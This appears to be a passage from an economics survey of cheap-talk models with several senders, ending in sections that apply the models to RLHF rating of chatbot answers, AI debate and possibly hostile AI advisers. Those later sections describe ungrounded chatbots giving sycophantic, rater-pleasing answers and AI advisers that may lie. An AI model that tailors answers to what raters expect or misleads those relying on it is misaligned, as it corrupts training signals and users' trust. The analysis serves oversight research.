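In the simplest case, two senders speak at the same time and both want a higher action than the judge does. She can act on the lower of their reports. If the state is 0.4 and one sender says so, the other changes nothing by saying 0.5, and saying 0.3 would lower the action, which he doesn't want. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, prove that a rule of this kind makes the truth an equilibrium whenever the biases point in the same direction. But each sender is indifferent between telling the truth and exaggerating, so he has a weaker reason to be honest than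 the expert who faces the max rule or the min rule.

This rule fails if the second sender hears the first. Suppose the first wants the action to be 0.1 above the state and the second wants it 0.2 above. When the state is 0.4, the first can say 0.5. The second wants an action of 0.6, so he prefers 0.5 to 0.4 and has no reason to correct the first. Krishna and Morgan (1999) prove in *A Model of Expertise* that a different rule can't solve this problem, because no equilibrium reveals every state when two informed experts speak publicly in turn.

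Krishna and Morgan find that when two experts are biased in the same direction, a decision maker gains nothing by adding the more biased one. Before the state is known, even that expert would agree that she should consult only the other. If the experts are biased in opposite directions, she gains from hearing both, unless both biases are extreme. Having the experts speak in turn does much less harm in the judge's game, where it raises the judge's error rate only slightly.

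When the senders speak at the same time but have opposite biases, the decision-maker needs a way to respond to conflicting reports. Suppose the state lies between 0 and 1, and one sender wants the action to be 0.2 above the state and the other 0.2 below it. The first reports 0.55 and the second 0.45. If only one of them has lied, either the state is 0.45 and the first has exaggerated, or the state is 0.55 and the second has understated it. The decision-maker can't tell which, but she can deter both lies by choosing 0, which is worse for either liar than the action he would have got by being honest.

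If each sender wants to move the action by 0.3, no action she takes deters both lies. When the state is 0.55, the second sender wants an action of 0.25, so he prefers 0 to the truth. When the state is 0.45, the first sender wants 0.75, so he prefers 1 to the truth. Any action in between also makes at least one of the lies worthwhile. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that full revelation is possible exactly when, for every pair of conflicting reports, some action leaves neither possible liar better off.

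Even with the smaller biases, the threat is questionable. After reports of 0.45 and 0.55, the decision-maker would choose 0 only if she believed the state was 0. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows this belief because honest senders never contradict each other. Ambrus and Takahashi also consider a stricter condition, under which nearly identical reports must lead to nearly identical beliefs. In two dimensions, if the set of states has a smooth boundary, this condition rules out full revelation however small the biases are, unless they point in the same direction. The judge, by contrast, expects her speakers to disagree because one of them is guessing, and Bayes' rule determines her beliefs when their messages tie.

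When a decision has several dimensions, the decision-maker can ask each sender about something on which he has no reason to mislead her. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that full revelation is then generically possible, however large the conflict of interest. Ambrus and Takahashi illustrate the method with a policymaker who divides a budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants too much spent on education, and a right-wing analyst wants too much on the military. The policymaker uses the right-wing analyst's report to set spending on education and the left-wing analyst's to set spending on the military, and healthcare gets the rest.

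The left-wing analyst can't affect education spending, so he can only move money between the military and healthcare, and on that question he agrees with the policymaker. The same is true of the right-wing analyst with education and healthcare. But if the reports call for 60 percent on education and 60 percent on the military, they can't both be true, and the policymaker again has to decide what to believe. Battaglini's construction avoids this problem by assuming that the set of possible states has no bounds, so spending could be negative. Ambrus and Takahashi show that when spending can't be negative, large biases prevent full revelation unless they are sufficiently similar.

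### Experts who choose what to find out

In the cross-verification model of Atakan and colleagues, two experts have the same preferences and first choose what to investigate. If they choose the same investigation, the decision-maker can check their reports against each other.

In one example, the decision-maker initially puts the probability of one of two states at 45 percent. The experts choose an investigation that moves her estimate to either 30 or 60 percent. A single expert would misreport the result, because he prefers the action she takes at 60 percent when the result is 30, and the action she takes at 30 percent when the result is 60. With two experts, she follows their reports if they agree. If they disagree, she acts as if the probability were 40 percent. Whatever the true result, the experts like that action less than the one she would have taken if both had been honest.

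She can't tell what the true result was, so the same response has to deter lying whatever it was. Atakan and colleagues prove that such a response always exists for the investigation that suits the experts best. The experts then do as well as if they could commit to honesty, but they are honest only about the question they chose to investigate. In this example, they would have reason to lie if they had investigated the state fully.

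### Senders who promote their own projects

*Multi-period competitive cheap talk with very biased experts* (Schmidbauer, 2016) studies senders who, like the two speakers before the judge, gain only if the decision-maker chooses them. Each sender knows the value of his own project but nothing about his rivals' projects, and he receives that value if she adopts his project. She wants the most valuable project but has no information of her own. If there is only one period, every sender promotes his project whatever its value, so she learns nothing.

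Senders may be more honest if the judge can wait for new projects. Suppose a single sender's project is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, and a payoff next period is worth 80 percent of the same payoff now. If there is one more period, in which the judge will accept whatever project he has, waiting is worth 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4 to him. He then recommends today's project only if it is worth more than 0.4. She can believe him, and the average payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.58. If she can keep waiting indefinitely, he recommends only projects worth more than 0.5, and the average payoff is 0.625.

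Adding a second sender can make senders stop being honest. Suppose that both recommend projects worth more than some threshold t, and that the decision-maker picks one at random if both make a recommendation. If a sender recommends a project worth exactly t, the decision-maker is certain to pick it when his rival holds back, which happens with probability t, and picks it half the time otherwise. Recommending the project is therefore worth t(1 + t)/2 to him.

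If he holds back, he gets something only if the rival also holds back and both start again with new projects. Two senders in the same position can't expect more than ½ each from a fresh start, and they have to wait for it, so holding back is worth less than t/2. He would rather recommend his project, so no threshold above 0 can be an equilibrium. Schmidbauer finds that informative recommendations can survive competition if most projects are poor but their average value is still high. A sender then has less reason to fear that a rival will preempt him, and more reason to wait. In some cases, the decision-maker does better by consulting only one expert.

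In *Competitive Cheap Talk*, Li, Rantakari and Yang (2016) get informative reports without waiting. In one of their examples, described by Schmidbauer, an economics department can hire either a microeconomist or a macroeconomist. Each field's search committee knows the quality of its own candidate and prefers to hire in its own field, while the head of department wants the better candidate. The committees can convey some information if their preference for their own field is weak enough. The judge's speakers have no such concern for quality, so she needs her own signal.

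### Forecasters tested against outcomes

A listener who can wait for outcomes can test forecasts against them, but this is of limited use when there is only one forecaster. A common test is calibration. If a forecaster often gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it should rain on about 70 percent of those days. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test in the long run, whatever the weather does, by randomising his forecasts in a way that depends on the record so far.

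*The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extended this to every test that ends after a fixed time and that a true expert is very likely to pass. The proof treats the test as a zero-sum game between the forecaster and nature. A forecaster who knew the random process nature uses would be very likely to pass by announcing it. The minimax theorem then implies that some randomized forecasting method passes with the same high probability against every process.

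An informed rival removes this protection. Suppose the chance of rain is 80 percent on half of days and 20 percent on the rest, in random order, and only the expert knows which days are which. The quack says 50 percent every day. Judged alone, he looks perfectly calibrated, because it rains on half of all days. But on days when the expert says 80 percent, it rains 80 percent of the time, which shows that the quack's forecast is wrong.

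Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, base a test called cross-calibration on this comparison. It checks each forecaster's record separately for each combination of forecasts. They prove that an expert who announces the true probabilities passes no matter what his rivals say. A false expert fails, except under a set of processes that is small in a topological sense.

*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) instead picks the forecaster who gave the higher probability to what actually happened. In the example, each day with the likelier weather multiplies the expert's lead by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and every other day multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the likelier weather occurs on 24 of 30 days, he ends up ahead by more than 300 to 1.

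The quack will rarely overcome this by luck. If the expert's probabilities are correct, the quack's probability for what happened, divided by the expert's, averages at most 1 whatever the quack says, so this ratio reaches 20 at most one time in 20. Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove that their test identifies the expert with any desired reliability within a fixed time, unless the two have made nearly the same forecasts on almost every occasion. The judge has only one noisy signal before she must choose, so the quack still has a substantial chance of being picked.

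### Senders for whom lies are costly

Lying can also carry a penalty of its own, such as a fine or a damaged reputation. Vaccari's *Competition in Signaling* (2021) studies two informed senders who want opposite decisions and face larger penalties for larger lies. Some equilibria fully reveal the state, but they depend on implausible beliefs. In the more plausible ones, both senders tell the truth when the state is extreme enough, and otherwise they sometimes lie. If the senders are in symmetric positions and contradict each other, the decision-maker follows the more extreme report, as the judge tends to do, though here large lies carry large penalties. Sanesi and Vaccari use this model to ask whether a second, oppositely biased news source helps an audience. It does if the new source's penalty for lying is high enough, because it then limits how far the first can mislead the audience and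 adds few distortions of its own. Even so, the sources' losses can outweigh the audience's gain. A sceptical enough audience can also learn almost everything from one source and do better than it would with two.

### The models compared

| Model | Who is informed | What the senders want | What deters or exposes a lie | Is truth an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks a speaker | One sender, and the judge slightly | To be picked | The judge's signal | Yes, for the expert |
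| Reputation | Each sender, imperfectly | To seem able | The state, seen later | Generically not |
| Forecasting contest | Each sender, imperfectly | To come closest | The state, seen later | No, but readers can undo the exaggeration |
| Known biases | Both senders | A different action | The other's report | Sometimes, if they speak at the same time |
| Chosen investigations | Both senders, as far as they choose | The action they prefer | The other's report | Yes, about what they investigated |
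| Own projects | Each sender, about his own | Adoption of his project | The value of waiting | At most in part |
| Repeated forecasts | One sender | To pass a test | A long record of outcomes | Not the question; an honest expert passes |
| Costly lies | Both senders | Opposite decisions | The cost of lying | In extreme states |

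## How real judges choose: advisers, news and chatbots

In the truth-telling equilibrium, the judge rejects any claim that conflicts with what she knows. If neither claim does, she leans towards the less expected one. Experiments and surveys suggest that most people can tell true claims from false ones on subjects they follow, but tend to pick whoever agrees with them on subjects they know little about.

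### Advisers who echo common beliefs

Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2023), in *‘Identify the Expert’*, gave 600 people a choice much like the judge's. The participants, who were representative of England and Wales in age and sex, answered ten economics questions online, each with two possible answers. After each question, they saw what two computerised advisers recommended. One adviser, the Expert, always gave the answer that more than 70 percent of surveyed academic economists agreed on. The other, the Populist, gave the most popular answer from a pilot study of 120 ordinary people, and was right on four of the ten questions.

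Participants knew how both advisers worked, but not which was which. At the end, they picked one to answer all ten questions for them. They earned £3.15 if they picked the Expert and £1.05 if they picked the Populist. In the first group of 200, only 32.5 percent picked the Expert, compared with the 50 percent expected from choosing at random.

A second group also learned how many questions they had answered correctly, which was usually enough to identify the Expert for certain. For example, if a participant learns that she got four answers right, and she agreed with one adviser four times and the other eight times, the first must be the Expert, because the Expert is always right. Yet only 42 percent of this group picked the Expert. A third group saw an earlier participant's answers and score instead of their own, so that nobody had to admit to a mistake, and 34 percent picked the Expert.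 Leaving out the cases in which both advisers agreed with the answers equally often raises these shares only to 45.6 and 38.4 percent.

Most people seem to have picked the adviser who agreed more often with the answers in front of them. Excluding ties, this rule fits 84.9 percent of choices in the first group, 62.6 percent in the second and 68 percent in the third. The rule works well for people who know the subject. The two advisers disagreed on six questions, so anyone who follows the rule and is right on more than three of those will pick the Expert. Participants with at least eight correct answers picked the Expert 80 to 100 percent of the time.

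The first group's choices were often reasonable, given how much participants thought they knew. Alysandratos and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to each participant's stated confidence in her answers. By this calculation, only 57 of the 200 participants should have chosen the Expert, and 69 percent of the group chose as they should have. The problem was that participants were too confident in their answers. On one question, they were on average more than 80 percent sure, but fewer than 30 percent were right.

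In the benchmark model, the judge's hint is noisy but never rules out the truth. Here, by contrast, the most popular answer was wrong on six questions out of ten. People who don't know that their beliefs are misleading will reject the expert for contradicting them.

Overconfidence can't explain how the other two groups chose, because they had all the information they needed. The Populist panders as much as a speaker can. Against a quack who panders, a judge who follows Bayes' rule favours the speaker with the less popular answer, as she did in the three-state example when the quack said 0 too often. That response keeps the quack from gaining by pandering in the truth-telling equilibrium. Most participants did the opposite, though they knew how the Populist chose his answers.

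*The Expert and the Charlatan* describes similar experiments that Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues ran earlier with 272 students at two British universities. Most of the questions had four possible answers, and in most sessions the Expert was right 85 percent of the time. The Charlatan, like the Populist, gave the most popular answers from a pilot study. Only 15 percent of students picked the Expert when they didn't know how the Charlatan chose his answers, compared with about 28 percent when they did.

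The students who knew could have worked out whom to distrust. The Charlatan's answers matched those of people in the pilot study 63 percent of the time on average. A student who expects to get 47 percent of the questions right should agree with the Expert less often than that. Either both are right, or both are wrong and happen to choose the same one of three wrong answers:

0.47 · 0.85 + 0.53 · 0.15/3 = 42.6 percent.

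The adviser she agrees with more often is therefore probably the Charlatan. By the same formula, she should trust the adviser she agrees with only if she expects to get more than 72.5 percent right. On average, the students thought they had answered about six of eleven questions correctly.

The students then went through the questions again, learning the correct answer after each one and free to switch advisers at any time. By the last question, 46 percent of the less informed group and 52 percent of the more informed group had chosen the Expert, whereas Bayes' rule would have led 70 to 75 percent to do so. The rule that best described their choices counted each adviser's correct answers but gave a head start to the adviser they had picked first. So people learn from feedback, but slowly, and many real judges never find out the right answer.

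### Reporters who want to look informed

The advisers in these experiments were computer programs with fixed rules. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) studied human speakers who gain from seeming well informed, as in the theory of reputational cheap talk. Their 94 participants each played 64 rounds, as either reporters or evaluators.

In each round, a reporter saw a ball's outer shell, which was blue or orange, but not its core. With probability one half, the shell was informative and had the same colour as the core. Otherwise, the shell was equally likely to be blue or orange whatever the core was. The reporter didn't know whether the shell was informative. If he saw a blue shell, he had to say "blue", but if he saw an orange one, he could say either colour. An evaluator then saw the core and estimated the probability that the shell was informative. The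 higher the estimate, the more the reporter earned.

The temptation to lie depends on how common blue cores are. If 60 percent of cores are blue, a reporter who sees an orange shell should think the core is orange with probability 2/3, so he does better to say "orange" if the evaluator trusts him. If 80 percent are blue, the core is still blue with probability 57 percent when he sees an orange shell. He then does better to say "blue", so truth-telling can't be an equilibrium.

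Once they had some experience, reporters chose to be honest 49 percent of the time when 60 percent of cores were blue, and 37 percent of the time when 80 percent were. The theory correctly predicts the direction of this change. But reporters lied about half the time even where honesty was possible in equilibrium and slightly more profitable, given how the evaluators behaved. About 41 percent of reporters lied most of the time under both conditions, while 30 percent were mostly honest under both, even where honesty cost them money.

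The evaluators sensibly gave more credit to accurate reports than to inaccurate ones, but they failed to allow for the reporters' incentives. When 60 percent of the cores were blue, their average estimate after a report of "blue" was 54 percent if the core was blue and 35 percent if it was orange. When 80 percent were blue, the estimates were 56 and 30 percent. The gap widened from 19 to 26 percentage points. It should have narrowed, because reporters said "blue" dishonestly more often in the second case, which made the report less informative. Meloso and colleagues show that evaluators would behave this way if they mistook accuracy for honesty.

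When computer programs that trusted every report replaced the evaluators, reporters learned to be honest in the case where honesty paid.

These results support the claim that speakers lean towards the expected answer when their reward is the listener's opinion of them. They don't show whether a judge can prevent this by choosing between two speakers, because each evaluator heard only one reporter and had no choice to make. The evaluators' mistake still matters for the judge's game, because a judge should notice if a quack begins to avoid extreme messages and favour those messages more. The evaluators failed to make a similar adjustment.

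### True and false news

Hörner and Onuchic also apply their model to news. The judge is someone choosing which of two sources to follow, and her private signal is her background knowledge. People with more background knowledge can more often tell which source is informed, so the same news can widen the gap in knowledge between them and everyone else.

This differs from the usual explanations, in which people have different information because they hear different things. Hörner and Onuchic contrast their account with Gentzkow and Shapiro's work, in which news companies pander to what their audiences already believe, and with Perego and Yuksel's model, in which competition leads outlets to specialise in issues on which audiences disagree.

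As evidence, they cite *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?* (Angelucci and Prat, 2024), which surveyed about 15,000 Americans over 11 months. Each month, a panel of journalists picked the three most important news stories about the federal government. The researchers added three false stories, either invented by the journalists or taken from the fact-checking website Snopes. Participants earned money for picking out the true stories.

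Angelucci and Prat estimate that 82 percent of people would pick the true story from a typical pair of one true and one false story. Partisans were only about 2 percentage points more likely to choose a true story if it reflected well rather than badly on their own party. Background mattered much more. People over 52 did 6 points better than younger people, and an older, college-educated white man with a high income did 18 points better than someone with none of these five characteristics. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for political preferences and media habits.

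In the benchmark's truth-telling equilibrium, a judge who picks the expert 82 percent of the time has a noise width of about 0.42. She is certain who the expert is 64 percent of the time, and otherwise thinks either speaker is equally likely to be the expert. A similar share of people in the survey, an estimated 66 percent, gave odds of at least three to one in favour of the true story. But 8 percent gave such odds in favour of the false one, which the benchmark judge never does.

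The survey is less clear evidence of how people choose between sources. Participants judged isolated statements, and many may have just remembered the news. The chance of completing a quiz successfully fell by 2 to 3 points for each month after a story appeared, which suggests that memory mattered. Angelucci and Prat also point out that they tested only major stories, and that people may come across more convincing falsehoods in daily life.

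A sharper test would be to compare which true stories people recognise. In the model, less informed judges learn the truth less often, but the truths they do learn are more often extreme. Hörner and Onuchic therefore predict that, among people who follow the same sources, surprising news will make up a larger share of the true stories that less informed people recognise. Theories based on partisanship don't predict this.

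Other evidence suggests that partisanship plays a larger role. Hörner and Onuchic cite experiments by Thaler, who found that people think news that suits their politics is more likely to come from a truthful source. Thaler also found that senders who gain from seeming truthful may tailor false reports to what their audience wants to believe, which is the pandering that the judge's tie-breaking is supposed to prevent.

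### Chatbot answers rated side by side

Hörner and Onuchic's main application is the comparison of chatbot answers. Developers first train a chatbot on large amounts of data, then use post-training to steer it towards the behaviour they want. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same question, and developers use these comparisons to build a reward signal that favours the kinds of answer people picked.

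The expert corresponds to a grounded system, which has access to the document, data or tool needed to answer the question. The quack corresponds to an ungrounded system, which lacks this access but can still produce a plausible answer. The rater wants to reward the grounded system but has only her general knowledge to judge by. Training rewards each system for being picked, and neither aims to mislead her.

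In the truth-telling equilibrium, every false answer comes from the ungrounded system. In the benchmark, its answers have the same overall distribution as the true ones. If the questions were about dates, it would name early and late years as often as they occur among the true answers, so nobody could recognise its guesses by their general pattern.

Hörner and Onuchic predict that false answers will be closer to what raters expect in two situations. The first is when correct answers are tightly concentrated, so an unusual answer may not be worth the risk. The second is when raters already trust the ungrounded system more than its rival. They then tend to believe it when they are unsure, so it does best to avoid answers they can rule out. If they put the odds at 60 to 40 in its favour and the noise width is 0.5, it keeps to the middle two thirds of the range, while a less trusted one would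 use the whole range.

Researchers could test these predictions by changing the subject of the questions or by telling raters the system's name and reputation. They could then check whether the errors move towards what raters already believed.

Hörner and Onuchic call these safe answers sycophantic, meaning that they appeal to what the rater is already inclined to accept. Their remedy is the judge's tie-breaking rule. When two answers are equally credible, the rater leans towards the more unusual one, so she never has to reward an answer she finds less credible.

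Real chatbots differ from the model's speakers in some respects. In the model, exactly one speaker is the expert, and each speaker knows its role. Two answers from the same chatbot may both be grounded, or neither may be. The grounded system can be fallible, since Hörner and Onuchic prove a version of their result for two imperfectly informed speakers. But they assume that the less informed speaker sees only a noisier version of what the other sees, which may not hold for two systems that search different databases.

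### When raters prefer agreement

Hörner and Onuchic cite evidence that raters like to hear their own views. Sharma and co-authors showed in 2024 that answers matching a user's beliefs score better in data on human preferences. Developers often train a second model to predict these preferences and then optimise the chatbot to score well on it. Sharma and co-authors found that this can make a chatbot more sycophantic and less truthful. Hörner and Onuchic also mention a 2025 survey by Huang and co-authors, which lists reinforcement learning from human feedback among the possible causes of false answers.

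But a general preference for agreement can be consistent with the equilibrium. The judge in the model also tends to pick messages that fit her beliefs, because she rejects those that her signal rules out. The equilibrium depends on what raters do when both answers seem equally credible, so a useful measurement would have to isolate those cases.

The three-state example shows what happens if raters favour the expected answer in such cases. The expected answer is 0, and the judge still rejects any message that her signal rules out. As before, the quack always says 0 if the judge picks the more extreme speaker in fewer than two thirds of the ties between different messages.

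| How often she picks the more extreme speaker in a tie | What the quack says | How often she picks the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (equilibrium) | −1, 0 or 1 | 72.2% |
| 1/2 | 0 | 66.7% |
| 1/3 | 0 | 61.1% |
| Never | 0 | 50.0% |

A judge who always favors the expected answer when in doubt does no better than if she ignored both speakers. The expert still does best by telling the truth as long as the judge sometimes picks the more extreme speaker in a tie. For chatbots, this would mean that the grounded system stays truthful, the ungrounded one gives only safe answers, and raters reward the wrong system more often.

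The expert may start lying too if the judge likes agreement enough to ignore her own evidence. Suppose she usually follows the equilibrium rule, but sometimes picks whoever named the more expected state, even when her signal rules it out. Suppose also that 0 is the more expected state, the true state is 1, and the quack says 0. If the expert tells the truth, he wins 5/6 of the time when she follows the rule, and never when she doesn't. If he also says 0, he wins half the time. So he does better by lying if she ignores her evidence more than 40 percent of the time. Both speakers then say 0 in every state, and she learns nothing from them.

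Real people may well pass this threshold on difficult subjects. In the second group of Alysandratos and colleagues' online experiment, 113 people had agreed more often with the Populist than with the Expert. About 61 percent of them picked the Populist, even though their score was enough to identify the Expert. This figure is only suggestive for chatbots, because choosing an adviser after ten questions about economics is a different task from comparing two chatbot answers.

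A rater may also reveal her opinion to a chatbot by the way she asks a question. In the model, the judge's signal helps her only because the speakers can't see it. Suppose the quack in the three-state example knows her signal is 0.5. The state must then be 0 or 1, and he can say either with equal probability. His message always passes her check, and she can't distinguish it from the expert's. She picks the expert half the time, however she breaks ties. A rater who wants to learn which system is better informed should therefore keep what she knows out of her question.

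### An adviser who may be hostile

Favouring unusual answers looks dangerous if an AI system might be trying to do harm. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) consider someone who has some information of her own and hears from a single adviser. With a known probability, the adviser truthfully reports what he knows. Otherwise, he can say anything. She wants the rule with the best expected result in the worst case.

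Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to one with a "trust region", a set of beliefs that the judge will adopt if the adviser reports them. If he reports a belief outside the region, she acts as if he had reported one on its boundary.

A simple case shows why. Suppose that a statement is equally likely to be true or false and that the adviser knows which it is. He is honest with probability 0.8 and otherwise says the opposite of the truth. She has no other information and must state a probability x that the statement is true. Her loss is the squared distance between x and the truth, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. When he says it is certainly true, her expected loss is

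0.8 · (1 − x)² + 0.2 · x²,

which is smallest at x = 0.8. So she treats his certainty as a probability of 80 percent. If he were honest exactly half the time, his report would tell her nothing, and she would do best to ignore it.

The judge favours extreme reports, while the listener in Dworczak and Smolin's model discounts them, because they face different problems. The judge only has to pick a speaker, and a wrong choice is equally bad for her whatever he reported. The listener acts on the report itself, so an extreme lie could lead her to make a large mistake. Someone using a chatbot may face both problems. She might reasonably reward the system that gave the more unusual answer but still be cautious about acting on it.

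*Friend or Foe* (2025) studies a designer who delegates to an AI system without knowing whether its aims match her own. If she gives little weight to the worst case, she should trust the system fully. As that weight grows, she should hedge in more groups of cases, starting with those where hedging brings the best return. Once the worst case gets more than half the weight, she should not trust the system at all.

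### Debates with steps the judge can check

Hörner and Onuchic's proof that debate doesn't help the judge leaves open whether AI debate would work. In these proposals, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. The proof covers cheap talk, where the quack can make any claim that the expert can, and the judge has only her signal to check it against. In a debate about mathematics or computer code, she may be able to check individual steps of an argument that she could not have found herself. Suppose two systems disagree about whether 8,633 is a prime number. She may not know, but if one of them says that 89 times 97 is 8,633, she can settle the matter by multiplying. A system that didn't know the factors would have little chance of guessing them. How much such debates can achieve depends on how many disputes can be settled by steps that a person can check, and on whether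 she can tell which steps matter.
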